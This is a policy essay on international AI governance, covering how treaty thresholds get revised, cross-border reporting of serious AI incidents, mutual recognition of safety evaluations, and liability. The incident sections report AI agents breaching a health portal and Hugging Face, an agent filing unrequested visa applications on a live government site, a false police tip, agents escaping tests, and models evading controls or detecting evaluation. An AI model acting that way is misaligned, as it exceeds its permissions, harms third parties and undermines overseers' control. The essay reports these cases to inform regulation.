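After 20 years, 39 of the 93 states, or 42%, have the 2006 text in all or part of their territory. Canada, China, the United Kingdom and the United States have it only in part. Germany and India still have laws based on the original text, and Argentina and Saudi Arabia passed new laws after 2006 that are not marked as based on the revised text.

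Even 42% overstates how readily states revise existing laws, because some of the 35 were enacting the model for the first time and could choose the newest version. The list marks only nine of the 35 as having updated an earlier enactment. The true number is higher, since Japan, for example, had a law based on the model in 2003 but has no such mark beside its 2023 law. A state with no mark for the 2006 text may also still have changed its law. Singapore widened its definition of an arbitration agreement in 2012 along the lines of the 2006 text, but its entry gives only the 1994 act.

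UNCITRAL has treated the amended version as standard since 2006, but still publishes the 1985 text because so many national laws are based on it. In July 2026 UNCITRAL adopted a third version to accommodate electronic documents. The new provisions include additions to three articles on arbitral awards in electronic form. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group II (Dispute Settlement)* (2025) dates the mandate for this revision to 2024, so it took about two years. That is a long time for a change recognising electronic documents, and each legislature must now decide whether to enact the change.

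Wide adoption also made the drafters cautious. At its October 2025 session, the working group kept the existing order of definitions, partly because many countries had adopted the law and renumbering would be inconvenient.

The same question about electronic awards arose for the New York Convention. In July 2026 UNCITRAL adopted a non-binding recommendation that courts should not refuse to enforce an award solely because it is electronic, rather than trying to amend the convention. Courts can follow the recommendation without waiting for ratification, but they can also ignore it. A similar recommendation might help clarify an AI treaty's definition of a serious incident, but it could hardly lower a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

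### Changing a threshold within six months

Suppose a rule requires developers to notify a regulator before releasing any model that completes at least 50% of the tasks in a standard test of hacking skill. On 1 January, national AI safety institutes find that models scoring 30% can already help criminals shut down hospitals, and they ask governments to lower the threshold by 1 July. The table assumes that the proposal is ready on 1 January and that governments use the rules described above.

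| Procedure | Earliest change | Main delay or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary treaty amendment | No fixed date | The Doha Amendment took eight years after adoption |
| Tacit acceptance, under IMO rules | About 24 months | Six months' notice, a year for objections and six months before it takes effect |
| Adjustment, under Montreal rules | About 12 months | Six months' notice and six months before it takes effect |
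| Annex, under aviation rules | Three months or so after the vote | Drafting usually takes longer, and states can notify differences |
| Revised model law | About two years for the text, at the 2026 pace | Every legislature must then act |
| National statute | Weeks or months | Changes the rule in one country only |

Only the annex and the national statute could meet the deadline. If the treaty's council votes on 1 March, the annex can take effect by 1 June. Aster's regulator then applies the 30% threshold. Birch keeps its 50% threshold but gives formal notice of the difference, so the other governments at least know about it. Cedar neither objects nor changes its law, so it is in breach.

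Under a model law, Aster's parliament could pass a one-line bill by May without waiting for the drafters. Birch might be delayed by an election, and Cedar's ministers might prefer to wait and see whether the hospitals are really in danger. On 1 July, the same AI model could require notification in Aster but be released without it in Birch and Cedar.

A better-designed model law would leave the threshold out of the main text and either let each country's regulator set it or refer to a list that an international body updates. Aster, Birch and Cedar could then change their thresholds on the same day without a new statute, though some constitutions restrict a legislature's power to accept future rules from a foreign body. A treaty can do the same. Under the 1961 UN drug convention, a commission of states can place a substance under international control after the World Health Organization recommends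 it, and the decision binds each party when it receives the notice.

An AI treaty could allow 30 days' notice before a technical council votes on a change, 60 days for objections and 30 days for companies to prepare. These steps would take 120 days, leaving about two months to test the evidence and draft the change. It would be harder to persuade the United States and China to give a council that power.

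### The cost of easy revision

A quick procedure weakens parliamentary consent. If a parliament ratified a treaty with a 50% threshold, its country could later be bound by a 30% threshold that the parliament never voted on. Under tacit acceptance, ministers may let the deadline for objections pass without telling parliament. A small country may also have nobody who can assess the proposal in time.

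In 2006, a US federal appeals court held that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were not law that American courts could enforce. This was partly because treating them as law would raise doubts about whether Congress could hand its powers to an international body. A threshold set by an AI council would probably face the same objection, although the case did not concern the protocol's adjustment procedure. Congress could reduce the risk by authorizing an American regulator to adopt the council's changes, but this would add another step.

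Companies would also be less certain which rules apply to them. A developer might spend months and hundreds of millions of dollars training a model below the threshold, then see the threshold lowered to cover it a week before release. Exempting models already in training would be fairer to the developer, but it would leave out the models that prompted the change. A sudden change would do little harm if companies only had to notify a regulator. If they had to stop training, the harm could be enormous, and governments would have good reason to insist on a slower vote.

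Governments may refuse to join a treaty if they cannot predict what it will require of them. Limiting what the council may change can reassure them. The Montreal Protocol, for example, allows adjustments only for chemicals already on its lists. An AI treaty could similarly let the council move the hacking threshold between 20% and 60%, but require an ordinary amendment to go outside that range.

Quick procedures can also loosen rules. A council that can cut a threshold from 50% to 30% in four months could raise it to 60% just as quickly if developers lobbied hard enough. A treaty could let the council tighten a threshold quickly for a year at a time. Making the change permanent, or loosening the original rule, would require a full conference vote.

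## Reporting serious AI incidents across borders

To revise a rule quickly, governments need to hear about the incidents that show it should change, but they often hear about them late. In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox.

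A warning about a serious AI incident usually crosses a border in two steps. The developer reports the incident to its own government, which then warns other governments. A model law can help countries adopt similar reporting duties for developers, but only a treaty can make a government answerable to other governments for warning them.

### What developers must report at home

The European Union and California already require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The table draws on the EU provisions quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* and DLA Piper (2025), and on the text of California's law at CounselStack.

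| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| What counts as serious | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Catastrophic harm; loss of control that kills or injures; theft of model weights that leads to harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade controls |
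| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Sharing abroad | Allowed with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement | The law lists state bodies and the federal government, but no foreign authority |

A voluntary EU code of practice defines "undue delay" more precisely by setting reporting deadlines, which range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. This duty will probably have little effect for now, because the EU has postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

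From the beginning of 2027, Illinois will join New York in requiring reports within 72 hours. China sets much shorter deadlines for cybersecurity incidents in general. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious incident, and most other network operators have had four. These rules would probably cover an AI agent that brought down a Chinese network. Many countries have no comparable rules. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

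The definitions of a reportable incident cause more trouble than the reporting deadlines. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that the EU and California mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed. But a developer may know that thieves have copied its model and never see what they do with it, perhaps in another country. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta think that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that threshold. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition.

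OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the incident, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider it reportable but warn that future ones may not be. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

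*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a better definition, which American federal agencies published in voluntary guidance in October 2026. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. The guidance also covers near misses. An Anthropic model probably caused a control incident when the practice form it had been told to fill in failed to load and it filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website.

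A deadline for reporting AI incidents only helps once someone has noticed the incident. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring companies to report within 72 hours of discovery would have informed the police a few days sooner at most, so a reporting law also needs to require companies to monitor their agents and keep logs.

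### The OECD's common format

Even a prompt report is of limited use if officials cannot compare it with others. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a non-binding format for this purpose. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items, chosen from 88 in four existing databases and classification schemes.

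Only seven of the OECD's 29 reporting items are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, information about the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country and the developer's name are all optional. This suits a public database that accepts reports from anyone, but a government deciding whether to disconnect a hospital from the internet needs to know which model is involved and whether it is still active. The OECD lets national authorities make more items mandatory. A model law could do this, and could also require reporters to say whether the agent is still running.

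The OECD also distinguishes an incident, which has caused harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly cause harm. A statute that used both terms could require reports of dangerous hazards that had not yet caused harm.

### Nuclear accidents

Governments had good guidance on giving nuclear warnings before they had a duty to give them. Experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, attended the meetings that led to the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The guidelines advised neighbouring countries to agree in advance to report any release of radioactive material that might cross a border and affect safety on the other side. They also recommended having contacts who could answer at any hour.

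On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation on 28 April, and Moscow announced the accident that evening.

Soon after the Chernobyl explosion, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board called for a treaty. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, experts from 62 countries produced a draft within five weeks, by mid-August. Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion. Entry into force required the consent of only three states, which they could give by signature alone.

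The convention's threshold closely follows the guidelines. But the guidelines only advised states to notify their neighbours, while the convention requires the state where an accident happens to notify the IAEA and any state that may be physically affected "forthwith". The notifying state must then promptly supply details such as the cause, the characteristics of the release and the weather forecast. The IAEA passes the warning on, even to affected countries outside the treaty. The guidelines had asked recipients to keep all information confidential, whereas the convention lets them use it freely unless the sender marks it as confidential.

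Much remains at the notifying state's discretion:

- The convention sets no radiation level for a reportable release, so the state where the accident happens makes the initial judgement.
- "Forthwith" has no limit in hours.
- Accidents with nuclear weapons fall outside the duty, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report them voluntarily.
- A state can opt out of both arbitration and the International Court of Justice when it joins.

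In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no government declared an accident. The concentrations in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so perhaps no duty to report applied, but other governments could not make Russia explain itself.

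### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's (WHO's) binding rules on outbreaks, leave governments less room to delay. The older rules required governments to report only a few diseases, and China was slow to report the SARS outbreak that began in late 2002. Governments adopted broader regulations in 2005, which took effect in 2007. These bind all WHO members except those that opt out by a deadline, and 196 states joined.

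A government must assess a suspicious event within 48 hours and notify the WHO within 24 hours of finding that it may be an international emergency. To decide, it asks whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it may spread abroad, and whether it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, it must notify the WHO. A few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, must always be reported. Gomez and colleagues borrow this idea for AI. They list events that would trigger an international response even before any harm occurs: an AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, or a developer losing control of its AI.

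The WHO may also act on reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to verify them. For example, on 31 December 2019 WHO staff found a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January 2020 and received it on 3 January, although the regulations require at least an initial reply within 24 hours. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new coronavirus by early January, but the genome became public only on 11 January, and China confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

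The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. An independent panel later concluded that it could have done so about a week earlier. The panel also criticised the many governments that waited through February to see what would happen, so slow notification was only part of the failure.

Governments amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. They add a higher alert level, a "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They also create a committee that helps countries comply but cannot punish them. The 24-hour deadline stays the same. The United States used the opt-out to reject the amendments in July 2025, then left the WHO in January 2026.

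### Why companies and governments keep quiet

Reporting an incident can harm the country that reports it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions, but nobody enforced that rule. If a government reports an AI incident, other countries might block its leading developer's products. A government might also stay silent to hide a weakness in its own defences, or a capability that its intelligence agencies use.

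Companies worry about lawsuits, trade secrets and their reputation. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, is valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as well as to safety researchers. A simple calculation shows how large the penalty for silence must be. Let *L* be what a company loses by disclosing an incident, *q* the chance that it comes out anyway, and *F* the fine for hiding it. If the company loses *L* whenever the incident comes out, reporting pays when

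*L* ≤ *q* × (*L* + *F*), or *F* ≥ *L* × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

If disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million, and hiding it carries a 20% chance of exposure, which would bring the same cost plus a fine, the fine must be at least $40 million to remove the financial incentive to hide it. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU can impose a stronger penalty, since its AI Office can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day a breach continues, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

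A model law can change all three numbers in the formula. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences. If a safe harbour halved *L*, the necessary fine would fall to $20 million. Protecting whistleblowers raises *q*, and if *q* reached 50%, a fine of $10 million would be enough even without a safe harbour. California already protects employees who reveal violations, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. The state also exempts incident reports from public records requests, and even the versions lawmakers see may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). This confidentiality makes reporting safer for companies but makes the reports harder for outsiders to learn from.

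A treaty can do little about a company's fear of lawsuits, but it can protect confidential information that passes between governments and let a secretariat ask questions when a victim or a researcher reports an incident first. GovAI observes that the public learned of recent AI incidents from researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers themselves. With so many possible sources, a government cannot count on keeping an incident secret by staying silent.

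### One incident under both designs

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in Aster on 1 March and uses stolen passwords to enter a hospital group's booking system in Birch. It cancels thousands of appointments but injures nobody, as far as anyone knows. The developer notices at noon on 4 March. Aster has the 72-hour reporting law from the earlier example, and Birch has the 15-day version.

If the model law covers loss of control without injury, the developer must tell Aster's regulator by noon on 7 March. Under California's definition, the developer might not have to report the incident. Aster's regulator may then warn Birch, but it doesn't have to, and it may hold back for fear that Birch will ban the model. Birch's own statute is little help if it applies only to developers in Birch. Without a warning, the hospital might mistake the break-in for ordinary crime, change its passwords and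 miss a copy of the agent on another server.

Now suppose there is no model law, only a treaty that requires governments to warn affected states within 24 hours of learning of an incident. Nothing obliges the developer to tell Aster about the incident, so Aster's 24-hour deadline to warn Birch may never start.

| Rules in place | Aster's regulator hears by | Birch hears by | If Aster knows and stays silent |
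|---|---|---|---|
| Model law only | 7 March | No deadline | Birch has no legal complaint |
| Treaty only | No deadline | 24 hours after Aster learns | Aster is in breach |
| Both | 7 March | 8 March | Aster is in breach |

With both, Birch hears four days after the developer noticed and a week after the escape. This is better than the month Australia waited, but still slow for software that can copy itself in minutes. If the model law set a 24-hour deadline for agents still at large, Birch would hear by 6 March.

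### A short treaty alongside a model law

The model law in this design would define an incident, set the format for reports and require companies to file them. The treaty could be as brief as the nuclear treaty. It would require governments to keep a contact on duty at all hours, warn affected states within 24 hours and answer the secretariat's questions. It could start with three members. Governments that signed the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration have endorsed sharing incident reports, though without a deadline.

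The treaty's definition of a serious incident would have to match the one in each country's statute. If one country's parliament narrowed the definition, its regulator would not receive some of the reports that the country owed to other governments. The treaty could prevent this by setting a minimum definition and leaving penalties, regulators and safe harbours to national law. If that definition were too broad, officials might miss an urgent warning among thousands of trivial ones.

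Some harms have no single event to report, and regular statistics would suit them better than emergency notices. For example, Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Requiring developers to report also fails when nobody controls the model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model might never learn of an attack, so the statute should also let victims report.

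Governments will hesitate to send some warnings, because an account of how an AI agent got into one hospital's computer systems could help a hostile state get into others. A treaty could limit the urgent notice to which systems are at risk and how to protect them, and leave the full investigation for later. Even so, the United States seems unlikely to promptly tell China about a flaw that American intelligence agencies were using.

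The United States is also unlikely to join soon, given its opposition to global governance of AI. California cannot sign a treaty, but its legislature could add foreign regulators to the bodies that may receive reports, if federal law allowed it. Without the United States, the countries where the damage appears would mostly use the treaty to warn each other. Those warnings would still be useful. If Birch and Cedar found the same agent in their hospitals, they could compare their logs and warn others before Aster admitted anything.

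## Recognising safety evaluations done in another country

Several governments now test frontier models to find dangerous abilities before release. If every country ran its own tests, developers would have to satisfy each government in turn. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies will not want to wait through many rounds of evaluation that produce the same evidence. Many smaller countries cannot run these evaluations at all. Mutual recognition would help with both problems.

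### What a government would be accepting

Suppose Aster's safety institute tests a new model's hacking skill, and Birch wants to use the result. The two countries must first agree on the test, down to its settings. Aster's institute must be competent and independent of the developer. It also needs enough access to the model, because testers who can only type in questions will miss things they could find with the safeguards switched off. Finally, Birch's regulator needs the legal power to rely on foreign work and the willingness to accept responsibility if that work is wrong.

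How much Birch has to trust Aster depends on what it accepts.

| Birch accepts | Example | What Birch still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The model completed 42% of the hacking tasks | Whether 42% is too dangerous, and what to do about it |
| A certificate | The model's safeguards meet an agreed standard | Whether meeting the standard is enough for release |
| A release decision | Aster has allowed the model onto its market | Nothing, except in an emergency |

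*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes agreements to recognise AI models approved under another country's rules. This is premature for frontier models, because most governments do not approve releases and so have no decisions for others to recognise. It would be more realistic to start by accepting safety evaluation data from other countries.

### What the joint tests found

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the main forum for this work. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network has published three joint tests, which it designed to compare methods rather than judge the models.

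In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks. On school maths problems, the scores they recorded for it were more than five percentage points apart, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The teams found that the gap came from differences in how their software read the model's answers and how long those answers could be. After they removed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the other two.

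The teams' scores also differed on a reading test, but this difference was not due to an error. The American team's score for the model was 82.7 out of 100, Singapore's was 77.5 and Britain's was 73.3. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining the instructions. A law requiring extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80 would have covered this model only on the American result.

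The second exercise covered ten languages. An AI model graded the answers, and people then checked its grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human and AI grades differed on more than 5% of answers in six languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Often the tested model had given harmful help after an opening warning, and the AI grader had missed it.

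Sometimes the right answer depended on the country. The Canadian team pointed out that a question about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright violations under Canadian law, because Eliot's copyright expired there in 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035.

The third exercise tested AI agents, which proved harder to grade. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. In the hacking part, British, Australian and EU teams started from common settings and found that the choice of benchmark affected success more than anything else they varied. They also found signs of test environment faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In a hacking test, such faults make a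 model look safer than it is. In one task, a wrong file name caused four of ten attempts to fail.

The methods are improving. For the hacking tests in the second exercise, the teams agreed on instructions in advance and used a common tool, which sped up the review. But *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, warns against treating the results as showing whether any system is fit for release.

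At a 2025 meeting in San Diego, the network's members agreed that evaluations should have clear objectives and be repeatable, but did not settle how flexible report templates should be, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). By July 2026 the network had finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers test settings and scoring. Members plan to focus particularly on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Paris Declaration, which promises comparable published results, also gives the network a role.

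An agreed test may not stay useful for long. In *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, Kovacs (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network Britain's institute had built for hacking tests.

### Who can run the tests

Membership of the network does not prove that an institute can evaluate a model on its own. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and a few others, such as Australia's, ran some tests. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles or lacked the means to do more.

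The exercises also mostly avoided the problem of access, since nearly all the models they tested were open ones that anyone could download. It is harder to get access to unreleased models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but only because the companies had agreed. Key companies have since promised outside evaluators access to their operations (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026), but a promise to one evaluator does not entitle a second country to repeat the test.

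### What the law already accepts

Under the EU's AI Act, another country's assessment bodies can certify high-risk systems, such as medical software, if the EU has an agreement with that country and once the postponed rules for those systems apply. The Act has no equivalent for frontier models. Their developers can show the EU's AI Office a British or Japanese evaluation, but the office has no duty to rely on it. California's law does not make release depend on passing a test, so there is no requirement that a foreign result could satisfy.

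Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that the White House had completed a testing framework. The White House is not releasing it publicly, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, so other countries cannot read it. Birch could hardly accept an American result without knowing what the test involved.

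Many countries belong to general agreements under which accreditation bodies recognise one another's work. The country index in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* counts membership as one sign of readiness to recognise AI certificates. That seems generous, since accreditation can establish that a laboratory follows a written standard competently, but governments have not yet agreed on one for testing frontier models.

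### Three precedents

Other industries have tried recognition under both binding and non-binding rules.

| | OECD system for chemical safety data | Common Criteria arrangement for IT security | EU–US mutual recognition agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding decision, 1981 | Non-binding arrangement, 1998 | Treaty, 1998 |
| Members | 38 OECD members and seven other countries | About 30 countries | The EU and the United States |
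| What they accept | Laboratory data | Security certificates | Test results, certificates and inspection reports |
| Check on evaluators | The OECD evaluates each country's laboratory inspectors | Experts from other members review each certifying body | Each side approves its own bodies, and the other can challenge them |
| Result | Saves about €309 million a year | Narrowed in 2014 | Worked in some industries and failed in others |

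The OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data* explains that the organisation can adopt decisions that bind every member that does not abstain. Under its 1981 decision, members "shall" accept safety data from one another if the laboratory followed the OECD's test methods and its rules on good laboratory practice. Governments inspect the laboratories in their own countries and the OECD sends teams to evaluate the inspectors, so a regulator does not need to know anything about a particular foreign laboratory.

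Each country still makes its own decision about the chemical, which makes the duty easier to accept. For example, the EU withdrew its approval of the weedkiller atrazine in 2004, while the United States kept it on the market. The test methods can also change without a new treaty. *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2025) reports 56 updates in June 2025.

The OECD also gives outsiders a reason to improve. A country that wants to join must first accept data from existing participants. Those participants don't have to accept its data until its inspectors pass an OECD evaluation.

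The Common Criteria arrangement covers products such as firewalls and operating systems and, by its own terms, is not legally binding. Originally, members recognised one another's certificates up to the fourth of seven assurance levels, at which evaluators examine a product's source code as well as testing it. But thorough evaluation depends more on the evaluator's judgement, and the United States in particular doubted that laboratories in different countries were reaching comparable results.

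In 2014 the members cut general recognition to the second level. They kept recognition at higher levels only for types of product for which experts had written shared requirements. A smaller group of European countries continued to recognise certificates above the fourth level for smart cards and similar devices, with which their laboratories had long experience.

Recognition is imperfect even within the narrower scope. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) found that 45.9% of survey respondents saw a lack of mutual recognition among the countries where their products were sold. One source of friction was that the United States listed certified products for two years and other countries for five.

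The 1998 treaty between the EU and the United States covered six areas, each with its own annex. It let European laboratories test products against American rules and American laboratories test products against European rules, so neither side had to change its standards. This worked for telecommunications equipment but failed for electrical safety, because the US workplace safety agency insisted on assessing European laboratories itself. The EU eventually suspended the electrical safety annex, and the annex on medical devices never came fully into operation.

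The annex on medicines took 21 years to implement fully. Each side was supposed to accept the other's factory inspections after three years of preparation, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was not satisfied that European inspectorates were equivalent to its own. Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections in 2012, and from 2014 its staff observed audits of the European inspectorates. The FDA recognised the first eight countries' inspectorates in 2017 and the last country's in 2019.

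### Legal form or immature tests

The EU–US treaty is the best evidence that legal form is not the main obstacle to recognition. All six annexes were equally binding, yet recognition came easily for telecommunications equipment and took two decades for medicines. The two sectors differed in how far regulators trusted the other side's evaluators and in how much harm a mistake could do. Frontier models look more like medicines in both respects.

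The Common Criteria retreat suggests the same thing. A treaty could have obliged members to keep accepting fourth-level certificates, but it would not have made the evaluations comparable. The OECD system is limited evidence that binding rules work better, because the OECD adopted its first test methods together with the duty to accept data, and that duty covers only data. Measuring a chemical's toxicity to fish is also easier than testing an agent that may detect that it is being tested.

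Even when a foreign evaluation is good enough, domestic law can prevent a regulator from recognising it. A model law could give regulators the power to rely on foreign evaluations and specify what an evaluation report must contain. Governments could enact such a law now without promising to accept anyone's results. A binding duty to accept results could come later, for one type of test at a time, once several institutes had repeatedly got similar scores when testing the same models.

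A country can recognise foreign evaluations even if institutes' scores don't match exactly. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and joint tests show that competent institutes' scores usually differ by no more than five points. Birch could accept any foreign score below 45% or above 55% and ask for a second test when the score falls between them. With gaps of nearly ten points, as on the reading test in 2024, the range for retesting would run from 40% to 60%, and recognition would save much less work.

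### Developers that look for a lenient evaluator

If one country's evaluation counts everywhere, developers have a reason to choose the country with the easiest evaluator. This can happen even if no evaluator is corrupt. In 2024, the British team got the lowest reading score because it gave the model less help, and a developer hoping to stay under a danger threshold would prefer such a team.

Choice can do damage even if every evaluator is equally careful. Let *m* be the chance that an evaluator misses a dangerous ability. If a developer can try *n* evaluators and submit only the best result, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one misses it is

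1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*.

If each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their misses are independent, a developer that tries three evaluators has a 49% chance of finding at least one that misses it. Recognition rules should therefore require developers to register each evaluation before it starts and disclose every result.

Money can also make evaluators lenient. In the 1970s American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested chemicals and drugs for their manufacturers, had fabricated results. A court convicted three of its former managers in 1983. The scandal helped produce the American rules on good laboratory practice, which the OECD drew on for its own. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators,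 do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings.

Peer review is a check on governments that tolerate weak evaluators. Before a country can issue Common Criteria certificates that others recognise, experts from other member countries observe its certifying body during real evaluations. They review it again at least every five years. That interval is too long for AI, but AI safety institutes could rerun a random sample of one another's evaluations every few months. The institute that ran the original evaluation would need to keep its logs and settings, and developers would have to let the institute repeating it use the same version of the model.

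When a review finds serious problems, the other members need a way to stop accepting results. The EU–US treaty lets either side contest a laboratory's competence and suspend recognition of that laboratory while the two sides investigate. Birch can stop relying on Aster if their arrangement is non-binding, but a binding agreement needs a suspension clause. Without one, Birch would have to either break the agreement or keep accepting evaluations it no longer believed.

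Birch might hesitate to suspend the United States, where many of the leading developers are. Under the OECD system, governments do not have to accept data from a country that has not passed its evaluation, but they may still consider it. If an AI agreement worked the same way, suspension might be easier because Birch would not have to ban American models. Its regulator would go back to checking each American evaluation for itself, at least until the American institute passed another review.

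## Compensating harm that crosses borders

A model can pass several careful evaluations and still hurt people, and someone then has to compensate them. Suppose the agent that escaped from a test in Aster and broke into hospital computers in Birch had locked doctors out of medical records, and patients had died. The patients' families would face four questions before receiving any compensation.

| Question | Why it is hard | What could answer it |
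|---|---|---|
| Which court will hear the case? | Birch's courts are near the victims, but Aster's can reach the developer | A treaty that names one court and closes the others |
| Which country's law applies? | One law may require proof of negligence and the other may not | A treaty, or a model law that makes the two laws alike |
| What must the victims prove? | Most of the evidence is on the developer's servers | A model law |
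| Can they collect the money? | The developer may own almost nothing in Birch | A treaty on judgments, a shared fund or compulsory insurance |

Victims can sue in the country where the developer has its money, but the court there may decline the case. In 1984 gas from a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Indian government and many victims sued the plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, in the United States. In 1986 a judge in New York ruled that the case belonged in India's courts. India had asked for more than $3 billion, and in 1989 the company settled for $470 million.

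A model law helps most with proof. It can impose strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm its product causes even if the developer took reasonable care. It can also make developers hand over their logs and carry insurance. If Aster and Birch both enact the model law, which country's law applies matters much less.

A country can also decide by itself to enforce foreign judgments. Most American states have passed one of two uniform acts under which their courts enforce foreign judgments that award money, provided the foreign court had proper jurisdiction and treated the defendant fairly. These acts work much like a model law, but the states have no obligation to other countries to enforce their judgments. Where no treaty applies, Chinese courts consider whether the other country would enforce Chinese judgments. One country can't create a shared fund by itself, because the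 fund needs several governments to promise contributions.

### Liability law in Europe, Britain and the United States

The EU has gone furthest in easing the victim's burden of proof. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), imposes strict liability for defective products, expressly including software, that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. If a victim makes a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

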